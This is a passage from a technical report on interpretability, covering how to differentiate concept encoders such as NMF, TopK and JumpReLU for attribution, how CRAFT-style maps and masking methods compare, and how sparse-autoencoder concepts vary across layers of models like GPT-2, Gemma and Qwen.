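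A ReLU encoder has the derivative wi where the pre-activation is positive and zero where it is negative. The derivative doesn't exist at zero, but software assigns a value there and the choice rarely matters. More importantly, a valid derivative can describe a bad code. If the rows of W are the atoms, the row for concept 1 is (1, 0), so "fresh" scores 1 and "lemons" scores 1.2. These add up to 2.2, the encoder's inflated strength for concept 1. The attribution is correct for the encoder, but it gives "lemons" a score for a concept that the word doesn't contain. Training can reduce this error by moving the rows of W away from the atoms.

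### Jumps that gradients miss

TopK has the same derivative as ReLU for the concepts it selects and a derivative of zero for the rest. With K = 1 and W equal to the atoms, the pre-activations at (2.2, 1.6) are 2.2 and 2.6, so concept 1 is inactive and its gradient is zero. If we hold a2 at 1.6 and raise a1, concept 1 stays at 0 until a1 reaches 3.2, where both pre-activations equal 3.2. Any further increase makes concept 1 jump from 0 to 3.2 and concept 2 drop from 3.2 to 0. The gradient of concept 1 is zero just before the jump and (1, 0) just after it, and neither value reflects the jump.

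JumpReLU has jumps at fixed thresholds. With a threshold of 2.4, concept 1 would switch on if a1 rose from 2.2 to 2.4, but its gradient at 2.2 is still zero. The zero gradient therefore shows only that a tiny change in a1 would have no effect, and isn't evidence that the input is unrelated to the concept.

Jumps also cause errors in the scores for active concepts. Integrated gradients, computed along a line from an empty input to the real one, normally add up to the full change in a concept's strength. Concept 2 has a strength of 2.6 under the same JumpReLU encoder. Along the line, its pre-activation rises steadily from 0 to 2.6, but the gradient is zero until the pre-activation passes 2.4. The integral misses the jump of 2.4, so the scores add up to 0.2 instead of 2.6.

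K-means is the extreme case because its strengths are always 0 or 1. The derivative is zero everywhere except on the boundaries between clusters, where it doesn't exist, so gradient methods give no information about a k-means concept. In the example, the boundary is again at a1 = 3.2 because both atoms have length 1.

Matching pursuit has a derivative as long as small changes leave its choice of atoms, and their order, the same. At (2.2, 1.6) it chooses v2 and then applies v1 to what is left, which gives

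∂z2/∂a = v2 = (0.6, 0.8) and ∂z1/∂a = v1 − 0.6·v2 = (0.64, −0.48).

The order changes when a1 passes 3.2. Concept 1, which was already active, jumps from 1.28 to 3.2, while concept 2 falls from 3.2 to 1.28. Orthogonal matching pursuit doesn't jump here, because its refitted code depends on which atoms it chose, not their order. It can still jump when a different atom enters the set.

### Differentiating an NMF code

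NMF finds each new code z by optimisation, so there is no formula for z to differentiate. CRAFT uses implicit differentiation, which gets the derivative from the conditions that the best code must satisfy. The derivation below keeps the dictionary V fixed, as it is when encoding a new input.

The code minimises ½‖a − Vz‖² over all z with no negative entries. Let μi be the rate at which this error would rise if zi increased. At the best code,

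Vᵀ(Vz − a) = μ, with zi ≥ 0, μi ≥ 0 and zi·μi = 0 for every concept.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. If a changes by a small amount da, the new code must satisfy them too, so the changes in z and μ obey

VᵀV dz − dμ = Vᵀ da, and μi·dzi + zi·dμi = 0.

The second equation splits the concepts into two groups:

1. For an active concept, zi is positive and μi is zero, so dμi = 0.
2. For an inactive concept with a positive μi, zi is zero, so dzi = 0. The concept stays at zero and has no gradient.

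Let S be the set of active concepts and V_S the matrix of their atoms. For these concepts, the first equation becomes V_SᵀV_S dz_S = V_Sᵀ da, and therefore

∂z_S/∂a = (V_SᵀV_S)⁻¹ V_Sᵀ.

At (2.2, 1.6) both concepts are active, and the formula gives the row (1, −0.75) for concept 1 and (0, 1.25) for concept 2. "Fresh" then scores 1 for concept 1 and 0 for concept 2, while "lemons" scores 0 for concept 1 and 2 for concept 2, so each concept traces back to the right word.

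At (0.2, 1.6), ordinary least squares would give the code (−1, 2), but NMF holds concept 1 at zero, and the best code is (0, 1.4). Increasing z1 from there would raise the error at a rate of μ1 = 0.64, so a small change in the activation cannot switch concept 1 on, and its gradient is zero. The row for concept 2 is (0.6, 0.8), which differs from its row at (2.2, 1.6) because the fit no longer involves two overlapping atoms.

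Between these two activations, concept 1 becomes active at a1 = 1.2. Its strength rises continuously from zero there, so NMF has a kink rather than a jump like TopK's. At the kink, z1 and μ1 are both zero, so the equations don't determine dz1. The formula also fails if the active atoms are linearly dependent, because V_SᵀV_S then has no inverse.

Fel and colleagues use a more general version. They collect the conditions for the codes and the dictionary into one function F that equals zero at the solution. If s stands for the codes, the atoms and all their multipliers, the implicit function theorem gives

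∂s/∂A = −(∂F/∂s)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂A.

Their program solves the corresponding linear system with the conjugate gradient method instead of computing this inverse, because the method only needs products of the matrix with vectors. Scikit-learn's NMF program doesn't return the multipliers, so Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver and started it from scikit-learn's solution to save time. They ran the factorisation in JAX and the image network in TensorFlow, so they had to join the two halves of the chain rule by hand.

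A simpler program should be enough when the dictionary is fixed. The multipliers then follow from μ = Vᵀ(Vz − a), and with 25 concepts the linear system has at most 25 unknowns. But the code z must be accurate, because a solver that stops early may leave a tiny positive strength where the true value is zero, and the formula would then treat an inactive concept as active.

### Unrolling the solver, or using the pseudo-inverse

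Unrolling treats each iteration of the solver as a layer of a neural network and backpropagates through all of them. One simple solver, projected gradient descent, repeats the step

z ← max(0, z − η·Vᵀ(Vz − a)),

where η is the step size. Every operation in it has an ordinary derivative or a harmless kink, so standard software can differentiate the whole sequence without any KKT conditions.

Backpropagating through the iterations takes extra memory because it needs the intermediate values from every iteration. The Kempner Institute's *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization (NMF)*, which documents the implementation behind Interpreto's NMF, gives a default limit of 300 iterations for encoding. The derivative can also converge more slowly than the code. In the two-atom example with η = 0.5, starting from zero, ten steps bring the strength of concept 1 to 1.05, within about 5% of the correct value.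 The derivative's row for concept 1 is then (0.95, −0.64), and its second entry is still 14% off.

Differentiating through a solver's unrolled steps gives the exact derivative of the code the solver returned, even if it stopped early. Costa and colleagues trace the idea of turning a solver into a fixed-depth network to LISTA (2010), and they use it to make matching pursuit trainable. Unrolling suits cases where the same short sequence of steps is used for both training and explanation. For a dictionary that is already fitted, implicit differentiation gives the derivative at the exact solution and takes less memory.

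A third option is to encode each activation a as V⁺a, where V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of V. V⁺a is the smallest of the codes that reconstruct a with the least squared error. This encoder is linear, so its derivative is V⁺ everywhere. Fel and colleagues reject it because it allows negative strengths. The table compares the three options in the two-atom example.

| Method | Concept 1 at (2.2, 1.6) | Concept 1 at (0.2, 1.6) | Concept 2 at (0.2, 1.6) |
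|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit differentiation | (1, −0.75) | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Unrolling, ten steps | (0.95, −0.64) | (0, 0) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Pseudo-inverse | (1, −0.75) | (1, −0.75) | (0, 1.25) |

The pseudo-inverse gives the correct gradients when both concepts are active. At (0.2, 1.6), where only one is active, it gives the inactive concept a nonzero gradient and the active concept the wrong gradient. With 25 concepts, most inputs leave some inactive, so these errors would be common. But (V_SᵀV_S)⁻¹V_Sᵀ is the pseudo-inverse of V_S, the matrix of active atoms, so the quick method becomes correct if we first drop every concept whose strength is zero.

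### Concept attribution maps

Once ∂z/∂a is available, any gradient method for explaining class scores can explain a concept strength instead. CRAFT does this to produce a concept attribution map, a heatmap over the image for one concept. For a picture classified as a chainsaw, CRAFT can draw separate maps for the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. An ordinary heatmap for "chainsaw" would combine whichever of these affected the class score.

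The maps also recover the positions that CRAFT loses by pooling. In the earlier pooling example, two positions with the vectors (1, 0) and (1.2, 1.6) had the pooled code (0.5, 1). Each position makes up half of the mean, so the contributions to concept 1 are

½·(1, −0.75)·(1, 0) = 0.5 and ½·(1, −0.75)·(1.2, 1.6) = 0.

All of concept 1 comes from the first position.

Fel and colleagues draw their maps with Grad-CAM, which averages gradients over positions, weights each channel of a convolutional grid by its average gradient, and keeps the positive part of the sum. When pooling comes directly after the grid, this matches the calculation above except for a constant factor and the removal of negative contributions. The maps are coarse because the last grid of a network like ResNet50 has only 7 by 7 positions. Each vector in the grid also depends on a large area of the image, so a bright square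 shows only roughly where the evidence is.

### Do the maps help people?

Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helps people predict what a classifier will do. Participants completed three training sessions. In each, they saw five images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predicted the classifier's output on seven new images without explanations. One group saw CRAFT's concepts and the attribution maps, and another saw only the concepts, so the difference between the two groups measures what the maps add. The table gives the average accuracy over the three sessions.

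| Explanation | Husky or wolf (a biased classifier) | Leaves (hard for non-experts) | Red fox or kit fox (complex errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap for the class | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

On huskies and wolves, the maps raised accuracy by almost 10 points. Accuracy was about 83–85% with either heatmaps alone or concepts alone, so the two seem to complement each other when people are looking for a bias. On leaves, the maps added only 1.5 points. Each group there had about 30 people answering 21 questions each, so a gap that small could easily be chance.

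People did worse on foxes with CRAFT than with no explanation, and the maps made no difference. Fel and colleagues note that no method they tested seems to beat the baseline here. People can apparently infer a wrong rule from an explanation when the classifier's mistakes are complicated.

The comparison between the two CRAFT groups is the most reliable part of the table, because the class heatmap results appear to come from an earlier study with the same design but different participants. The experiment supports showing people where a concept is. It didn't include maps made with a cruder derivative, so it isn't evidence that people need the exact derivative from implicit differentiation.

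### Scores before the threshold, and smooth substitutes

For encoders with jumps, a simple alternative is to explain the pre-activation ui = wi·(a − b) + ci, whose derivative is wi everywhere, instead of the strength. The two are equal for an active TopK or JumpReLU concept, so the ordinary gradient doesn't change, but integrated gradients recover the part they lost at the jump. For an inactive concept, explaining the pre-activation shows which words bring the concept closer to its threshold.

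With TopK, the threshold depends on the other concepts, so it is better to explain a concept's margin over its competitor. In the Top-1 example, the margin of concept 1 is

u1 − u2 = (0.4, −0.8)·a = −0.4.

"Fresh" contributes +0.4 to it and "lemons" contributes −0.8. Concept 1 is inactive because of "lemons", and neither the gradient of z1 nor the gradient of u1 would show this. For NMF, the quantity −μi can be used in the same way. It is zero for an active concept and negative for a concept that the non-negativity constraint holds at zero.

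Another option is to replace the jump with a smooth curve. For JumpReLU, that could be

zi = ui·s((ui − θi)/T),

where s is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and T sets how gradual the rise is. K-means can similarly use soft assignments, which depend on the distance to every cluster centre.

The drawback is that the choice of T can determine the answer. For concept 1, with a pre-activation of 2.2 and a threshold of 2.4, the derivative with respect to the pre-activation is about 2.4 if T = 0.1 and about 0.005 if T = 0.02. Both settings approximate the same jump, and the original encoder gives no basis for choosing between them. A smooth substitute is most convincing when the ranking of words stays the same over a wide range of T.

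### Masking parts of the input

Perturbation methods hide parts of the input, run h and the encoder again, and record how zi changes. Because they don't use derivatives, they work with every encoder in this report, including k-means. They also detect jumps in zi, because the changes they make to the input are large.

For NMF, each masked input requires a new optimisation, but Fel and colleagues point out that this is a non-negative least-squares problem. Solving it takes little computation compared with a pass through a deep network. The second part of the network, g, doesn't have to run.

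Occlusion, RISE and the total Sobol index work as they do for concepts, but hide words or image patches instead. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a linear model that predicts zi from which words remain. It usually gives more weight to texts close to the original. KernelSHAP also fits a linear model, but weights the texts so that the model's coefficients estimate Shapley values. A word's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over all possible orders of adding the words.

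Top-1 shows how these methods differ. The strength of concept 1 is 1 for "fresh" alone and 0 for "lemons" alone, for both words together and for an empty text. The table gives the scores for concept 1 on the full text, with LIME weighting all four word combinations equally. The compute figures are for a text of n words and N random masks, or N random designs for Sobol.

| Method | Runs of h | Runs for 20 words | "Fresh" | "Lemons" |
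|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 forward, plus 1 backward per concept | 1 forward, plus 1 backward per concept | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | n + 1 forward | 21 | 0 | −1 |
| LIME | N forward | At least 21 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| KernelSHAP | N forward, or 2ⁿ for exact values | User's choice, or 1,048,576 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| RISE | N forward | User's choice | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index | N·(n + 2) forward | 704 with N = 32 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

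The gradient detects neither word's effect. Occlusion shows that "lemons" suppresses the concept, but it assigns no importance to "fresh", because removing "fresh" from the full text leaves the concept's strength at zero. LIME and KernelSHAP detect both effects because they also use the empty text, and comparing "fresh" alone with the empty text shows that "fresh" can activate the concept. The Sobol index shows that both words matter but not that they work in opposite directions.

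Poché and colleagues estimate that attributions typically take 10–100 forward passes or 5–20 gradient computations, which takes seconds. Those figures are for explaining a model's outputs, but the number of passes should be similar for a single concept. Masking becomes relatively more efficient as the number of concepts grows, because one masked run gives the strengths of all of them, while gradients need a separate backward pass for each. Explaining all 80 active concepts of an autoencoder on a text of 20 words would take 21 forward passes with occlusion, compared with 80 backward passes with plain gradients.

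Masking words in a text or covering parts of an image with grey patches may produce activations unlike any the encoder was fitted to, and the result depends on what replaces the hidden part. Masking also misses redundant words, just as it misses concepts that can substitute for each other. Hiding several words at once can detect redundant words, but it requires more runs.

The choice of method depends on the encoder. Gradients are a good start for PCA, ICA and ReLU encoders, and for NMF with the formula above. For TopK and JumpReLU, gradients of the pre-activations take little compute and are a reasonable first step, and masking can then check whether the words they highlight switch the concept on or off. For K-means, masking is the only option unless the user accepts soft assignments.

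### Interpreto's flags and its code

Interpreto gives each concept model two flags, one for whether the encoder is differentiable and one for the decoder. Interpreto's *Base Classes* defines the encoder flag as whether the operation that turns activations into concepts is differentiable. A single yes or no cannot express most of the distinctions above. For example, the library's code sets both flags to true for every factorisation method, from PCA to NMF and k-means. For k-means this is mathematically defensible, since the derivative exists almost everywhere, but that derivative is always zero and so is useless for attribution.

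The flag also doesn't guarantee that the software can compute the gradient. NMF encodes with an iterative solver, and the Kempner Institute's documentation does not state whether gradients pass through it. The class names SkPCA, SkICA and SkKMeans suggest that the PCA, ICA and k-means encoders use scikit-learn, which does not track gradients. If so, an encoder could be flagged as differentiable and still return a code with no gradient path back to the input.

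For sparse autoencoders, Interpreto's constructor doesn't set either flag itself. Interpreto's encoding function gets both the pre-activations and the final strengths from the underlying library but returns only the strengths, so a user who wants to explain pre-activations has to call the underlying autoencoder directly.

The encoder flag has had little practical effect so far, because the feature that would need it, input-to-concept attribution, doesn't exist yet. An early version of Interpreto's home page, from before the library was on PyPI (the standard index of Python packages), listed the feature among techniques to be added soon. The library has a function for it that takes the inputs, a concept's number and an attribution method, but in both older and newer versions of the code, calling it only produces an error message that it is not implemented yet. The description of version 0.4.20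 in Interpreto's *Interpretability toolbox for LLMs* lists the feature for "the future".

Before relying on any encoder's gradient, a user can test it with a few lines of code. Choose an activation a, a random direction d and a small step ε, and compare the software's value of (∂zi/∂a)·d with

(zi(a + εd) − zi(a − εd)) / 2ε.

If the software returns an error or no gradient, the encoder has interrupted backpropagation. If the computed gradient differs from the finite-difference estimate, either the gradient is wrong or the finite-difference step has crossed a jump or a kink. If both are zero, the concept may be inactive, so the test should include activations on which it is active.

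Occlusion is possible with Interpreto's existing functions. The user masks one word at a time, collects the activations, encodes them and compares the concept's strength at the chosen token with its strength in the original text. Replacing a word is safer than deleting it, because deletion shifts the later tokens and the comparison could use the wrong one. In a left-to-right model, only the chosen token and those before it can affect the result, so later words don't need to be masked.

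## How the concepts change from layer to layer

An encoder describes the activations at one split point, so moving the split point gives a different dictionary. Researchers who fitted encoders at several depths of the same network found that the concepts differ in what activates them, how many are active at once and how well they reconstruct the activations. These differences come partly from what the network computes at each depth and partly from using the same dictionary size, sparsity setting or score at every layer, even where it is unsuitable.

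### Late layers of image classifiers merge concepts

The last layer of an image classifier is usually linear, so the layers before it have to arrange the activations so that flat boundaries separate the classes. Activations of images from the same class therefore move closer together towards the end of the network, an effect called neural collapse. Fel and colleagues argue in the CRAFT paper that this also merges concepts. An earlier layer might have separate directions for a parachute's canopy and for the person hanging below it. Both are evidence for "parachute", so later layers can map them to nearly the same direction. An encoder fitted to one of those later layers would return a single concept that is hard to interpret.

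This happens in the two-atom example, where each atom adds 1 to the output per unit of strength, so the codes (1, 2), (3, 0) and (0, 3) all give an output of 3. No encoder fitted on the output could therefore separate the two concepts, although one fitted on the activation can.

CRAFT's remedy is recursion, which means going back to an earlier layer for any concept that a person doesn't understand:

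1. Factorise the activations of the class's image crops at a late layer.
2. Choose an unclear concept and keep the 10% of crops on which it is strongest.
3. Run these crops through the network again and record their activations at an earlier layer.
4. Factorise the new activations. The resulting atoms are the sub-concepts.

A user can repeat the steps on a sub-concept to build a hierarchy. Fel and colleagues point out that ordinary concept extraction is already one such step, because the images of a class share a label at the output and factorising an earlier layer's activations splits them into concepts.

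The sub-concepts are directions at a different layer from their parent, so their strengths don't add up to the parent's strength. Scoring their effect on the output also means running a longer second part of the network, which is normally less linear.

### Human tests of the sub-concepts

Fel and colleagues tested the recursion with 36 machine learning experts and 37 people with no particular knowledge of computer vision. In the intruder test, participants saw five crops from one class, four showing the same concept and one, the intruder, showing another. The intruder should be easy to spot if the concept is coherent, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In the choice test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a sub-concept and its parent, and chose which of the two groups of images it fitted better.

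| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder, parent concept | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the intruder, sub-concept | 74.8% (p = 0.18) | 67.0% (p = 0.043) |
| Chose the sub-concept's group | 76.1% (p < 0.001) | 75.0% (p < 0.001) |

The intruder results are weak evidence for recursion. Both groups improved by about five points, but the experts' gain could easily be due to chance, and the non-experts' gain would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing two groups. The parent concepts were also already fairly coherent.

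The choice test gave a much clearer result, but it was easier to pass. A sub-concept's group is narrower than its parent's, so a crop from it will usually resemble the rest of the group more closely. Splitting the same 10% of crops at the original late layer would also produce narrower groups. Without that comparison, the tests support splitting a concept, but they don't show that the benefit comes from using the earlier layer.

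### Why the last block of ResNet50 scored best

The 2023 comparison of PCA, NMF and k-means, also by Fel and colleagues, seems to support the opposite conclusion. They fitted all three methods to the outputs of four successive blocks of ResNet50, using the same ten ImageNet classes and five measures as before. Overall, the results tended to be better at the last block. They also scored the concepts at each block with eight attribution methods and ran the deletion, insertion and μ-fidelity tests. The results of all three tests were also better at the end of the network.

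This can be true even if late layers merge concepts. Suppose they merged them completely, so that every picture of a lemon produced the same activation. One atom would reconstruct all these activations with zero error. Every refit would return the same atom, every reconstruction would be a real activation, and the single concept would account for the activation's entire contribution to the class score. The explanation would pass nearly every test, but it would be circular, because its only concept would be "lemon".

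ResNet50's last layer is far from this extreme, since NMF still had a relative error of 0.57 there. But the closer a layer gets to it, the easier the activations are to reconstruct and the harder the concepts are to separate. The scores and the human tests therefore measure different things, and Fel and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the concepts when they compared blocks.

Another reason the attribution tests favour the last block is that only average pooling and a linear layer follow it, and several attribution methods are optimal when g is linear. After the earliest block, g contains most of the network. The CRAFT paper similarly notes that TCAV's scores depend on gradients, which become noisier the farther the layer is from the output. High scores at the last block are therefore good evidence that we can measure a concept's effect there, but not that the concept is clear.

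Some of the other scores are hard to compare across blocks. The two distances from real activations depend on scale, which can change from block to block. The blocks also range in width from 256 to 2,048 channels, so the same number of atoms covers a different share of the dimensions in each block.

### Sparsity and reconstruction in GPT-2 small

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, an informal post from the winter of 2023–24, released one of the first public sets of encoders to cover a whole language model. The 12 sparse autoencoders each have about 25,000 concepts and were fitted on 300 million tokens, with the same L1 penalty weight at every layer. The table gives the results for half of the layers.

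| Layer | Variance explained | Active concepts per token | Live concepts | Loss with reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 12 | 80% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 26 | 86% | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.9% | 50 | 100% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.1% | 71 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.1% | 54 | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59 | 100% | 3.57 |

The original model's loss is about 3.3. The number of active concepts rises sixfold up to layer 9 and then falls, while the variance explained drops almost steadily until the last layer. The loss follows neither pattern closely. It barely changes between layers 6 and 9, although the reconstructions get worse.

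The post credits Georg Lang with an explanation for the growing number of active concepts. Residual vectors get longer with depth, and a constant penalty weight enforces sparsity less strongly when activations are larger. Suppose a single concept has a true strength of s and the penalty weight is 0.32, as in the earlier example. The best strength is then s − 0.16, or zero if s is smaller than 0.16. The encoder therefore switches off a concept with strength 0.1. If the activations are ten times as long, the concept's strength is 1, and the encoder keeps it at 0.84. The number of active concepts can therefore rise with depth even if the network represents no more of them.

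This can't explain why reconstruction gets worse, because weaker pressure for sparsity should make it better. So the later layers of GPT-2 small do seem harder to describe with 25,000 concepts. Each token's vector may combine more concepts there, or the layer may represent more concepts than the dictionary has atoms.

The share of live concepts seems to support the second explanation, since a fifth of the dictionary went unused at layer 0 but all of it was used from layer 6 onwards. However, the relatively stronger penalty at early layers could also have killed concepts. The post later reported that a bug had kept the technique for reviving dead concepts from working as intended.

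The post's examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that concepts shift from parts of words to themes from early to later layers. One concept at layer 2 responds to the letter "c" where the tokeniser has split it from the rest of a word. A concept at layer 5 responds to thanks and apologies, and one at layer 10 to violence and conflict. Early concepts aren't always simple, since layer 2 also has one for the word "President" that promotes the first names of presidents.

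### Suites that cover every layer

Later suites control sparsity directly. McDougall and colleagues fitted autoencoders to every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with the same dictionary sizes and targets of 10 and 100 active concepts at each layer. They also rescaled the activations separately for each site, which removes the problem with vector length. *Qwen-Scope* covers all layers of seven Qwen models, which have 24 to 64 layers, with K set to 50 or 100. In both suites, the number of active concepts at a layer is a setting, so it doesn't measure how many concepts the layer needs.

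McDougall and colleagues' multi-layer models give better evidence on how concepts change from layer to layer. These models include crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that reconstruct several layers at once. Each concept has an encoder at one layer and can help reconstruct that layer and later ones. When the number of active concepts can vary by layer, it rises through the network and drops near the end.

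That resembles the pattern in GPT-2 small, and growing vectors can't be the cause here because each layer is scaled separately. The match isn't exact, because a crosscoder detects a concept at one layer and can then use it to reconstruct later layers. A low number near the end could mean few new concepts appear there, even if many earlier ones remain.

*Qwen-Scope* also tests how useful the concepts at each layer are for detecting toxic text. It ranks each layer's concepts by how much more often they are active on toxic texts than on clean ones, keeps the top one, two, five or ten, and labels a text toxic if any of them is active on any token. The English data had 4,000 texts for choosing concepts and 1,000 for testing. The best F1 score exceeded 0.90 for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and the highest scores came from a narrow band of middle-to-late layers.

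Earlier layers may still contain the information. A rule with at most ten concepts works best where one concept covers a whole category. If an early layer has a separate concept for each insult, ten of them will miss most toxic texts, even though the full dictionary might be enough to detect them. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how broad the concepts are than about when the network recognises toxicity.

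The same experiment covered 13 languages. For each pair of languages, *Qwen-Scope* lists the ten concepts most associated with toxicity in each language, then divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. This overlap was largest in the middle layers and among European languages. The peak in the middle layers would make sense if early layers mostly represent the words themselves and late layers prepare output in a particular language, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

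Concepts chosen on English text also worked on several other languages. The best layers for this were deeper in the 8B model than in the 1.7B model, so a result about layer 15 in one model may not hold for layer 15 in another.

### What activates a concept and what it promotes

Most descriptions of a concept come from the texts that activate it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, also describe what a concept does to the model's output and how the two ends are related. They sampled 50 concepts from each of five layers of Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of about 16,000 concepts, and built an AI agent that writes three descriptions of each concept and tests them:

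1. For the input description, a language model writes prompts that should activate the concept and similar prompts that shouldn't. The input score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two sets.
2. For the output description, the agent amplifies the concept and records which tokens become more or less likely. The description gains points for covering promoted tokens and loses points for covering suppressed ones.
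3. For the functional description, which connects the two ends, a language model judges how well the evidence supports the connection, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The agent then revises any description that fails its test, for up to ten rounds. The table shows the average scores before and after these revisions.

| Layer | Input score | Output score | Functional score | Concepts passing all three tests |
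|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.23 → 0.68 | 2.92 → 3.94 | 10% → 84% |
| 6 | 0.82 → 0.94 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 2.72 → 3.86 | 6% → 74% |
| 12 | 0.82 → 0.92 | 0.28 → 0.66 | 2.94 → 3.92 | 6% → 74% |
| 18 | 0.80 → 0.91 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 2.62 → 3.94 | 4% → 78% |
| 24 | 0.79 → 0.94 | 0.47 → 0.70 | 3.68 → 4.28 | 14% → 90% |

Layer 0 concepts are the easiest to describe from their inputs. Many of them respond to parts of words, capital letters or punctuation, so a few examples are enough to find the rule. Layer 6 has more associations between words, and by layer 18 many concepts concern meaning and take several rounds to describe well.

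Revising the descriptions removes much of the difference between layers. The gap between layers 0 and 24 falls from 0.13 to 0.02 in input score and from 0.24 to about 0.02 in output score. A better conclusion is that deep concepts take more work to describe, although the first descriptions alone would suggest that they are much less clear on the input side.

Layer 24 still has the highest functional score, but the test's design probably favours it. Very little of the network follows layer 24, so amplifying a concept there raises the scores of related tokens almost directly. The effect of a layer 0 concept passes through nearly all the later layers and may depend on the context. Liu and colleagues caution that the result concerns how easily one can recover an explanation and doesn't show that every deep concept is a better target for changing the model's behaviour.

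What a concept responds to often differs from what it promotes. Among the 215 concepts with good descriptions of both, 29.3% had the same meaning in each. Another 63.7% responded to one thing and promoted something related, such as a layer 12 concept that responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations like Malibu and Puglia. For the remaining 7%, the evidence didn't support a connection. One of these, at layer 0, responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

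These shares are approximate. When two researchers labelled 40 concepts independently, they agreed on the type of relation for 70% of them. Two language models gave the same verdict on whether a functional description passed in 80% of cases. Even so, a label based only on activating texts is a risky guide to what a concept does. An early concept's label can describe its inputs accurately but give little information about its effect.

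### Whether one concept stays active across layers

Using a separate dictionary for each layer makes it hard to follow a concept from one layer to the next, because someone has to decide which atoms correspond. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) avoid this by fitting one sparse autoencoder to residual stream vectors from all layers. Each layer's vector is a separate training example, so a concept can be active at one layer, several or all of them. The main experiments used Pythia language models and a TopK encoder with 32 active concepts per vector and 64 concepts in the dictionary for each dimension of the residual stream.

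Lawson and colleagues found that most concepts were active at several layers over 10 million tokens, but that for a single token, a concept was usually active at only one layer. They had expected a concept to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream carries information forwards.

To measure this, they turn a concept's activity into a distribution over layers by dividing its strength at each layer by its total strength over all layers. They then compare the variance of that distribution for single tokens with its variance over all tokens.

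Suppose a concept is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another. Over both tokens, its average layer is 6 and the variance is 9. For each token alone the variance is 0, so the ratio of single-token variance to overall variance is 0. If the concept were equally active at all seven layers from 3 to 9 on both tokens, the variance would be 4 for each token alone and for both together, and the ratio would be 1.

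The measured ratio was only about 1–10%. Across all tokens, however, a typical concept's layer varied widely, with 54–88% of the variance for all concepts combined. The same concept therefore tends to appear at different layers on different tokens.

One explanation is that the network keeps the information but changes its direction, so that a fixed atom no longer matches it. In larger models, vectors at neighbouring layers were more similar and concepts were active over more layers, which fits this explanation. Lawson and colleagues also used a learned linear map, known as a tuned lens, to translate each layer's vectors into the coordinates of the last layer. For single tokens, concepts then became active at slightly more layers, but the overall results hardly changed.

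The encoder could also switch a concept off while the network still carries it unchanged. Residual vectors grow with depth, and Lawson and colleagues rescale them all to the same variance, so an unchanged contribution becomes smaller in the encoder's input. For example, a contribution of length 2 is a fifth as long as a vector of length 10, but only a twentieth as long once that vector has grown to length 40. Other concepts can then replace it in the top 32. An inactive concept is therefore poor evidence that the network has erased the information, especially with a TopK encoder.

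The shared dictionary also misses more than separate ones do. For GPT-2 small, a shared dictionary of 49,152 concepts covered all 12 layers, and its reconstructions raised the loss by 0.76. Each of the 12 separate autoencoders had 24,576 concepts and raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.27. The comparison is rough, because the separate autoencoders mostly had more active concepts and the evaluation texts differed. Still, some of the information that persists across layers may be in what the shared dictionary fails to reconstruct.

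McDougall and colleagues found more continuity between layers when they built multi-layer models from single-layer dictionaries. Joining the dictionaries produced many near-duplicates, atoms at different layers that represented roughly the same concept. They therefore chose concepts from the earliest layer first and, for each one, excluded the most similar concepts at later layers. They measured similarity by comparing the early concept's atom with the later concepts' encoder weights.

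This is compatible with what Lawson and colleagues found, because two layers can each have an atom for the same concept even if few tokens activate both. McDougall and colleagues still list how to match concepts across neighbouring layers as an open problem.

### Separating depth from the settings

Every comparison of layers holds some setting fixed, and the choice affects where the differences appear. With a fixed L1 weight, both the number of active concepts and the reconstruction error can change between layers. Fixing K keeps the number of active concepts the same, but the error can still change, and so may the meaning of the concepts. If a middle layer needs more active concepts than an early one, K = 50 might be enough for the early layer and too few for the middle one. Too low a K makes an encoder merge concepts, so the middle layer's concepts would look broader than the early layer's,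 even if the network represents them separately.

A fixed dictionary size can have a similar effect. Suppose an early layer represents 10,000 concepts and a later layer 100,000, all equally clear. A dictionary of 25,000 atoms can hold every concept from the early layer but has to merge or omit most of those from the later one. Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 atoms for every layer, which allows a partial check. If a trend with depth shrinks in the larger dictionaries, the smaller ones were probably too small. Comparing layers at the same reconstruction error, as well as at the same number of active concepts, would help rule out an effect of sparsity.

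Claims that two layers have different concepts also need a baseline from a single layer. Paulo and Belrose found a 30% overlap between dictionaries trained with different random seeds. If the dictionaries and the matching rule were similar, a 30% match between layers 10 and 11 would not be evidence that concepts change with depth. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries trained with extra random seeds for one combination of dictionary size and sparsity at four depths of each model, so researchers can measure how much two dictionaries for the same layer differ before comparing different layers.

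## Choosing one layer or several

The best layer depends on what the encoder is for. A layer that is good for detecting toxic text may be a poor place to change what the model writes. The procedure below combines the checks from earlier sections and does not come from any single paper.

1. State the purpose, and choose the score that would show success before fitting anything.
2. Shortlist three to five depths spread over the network. A linear classifier on the raw activations is a quick way to rule out layers that lack the relevant information.
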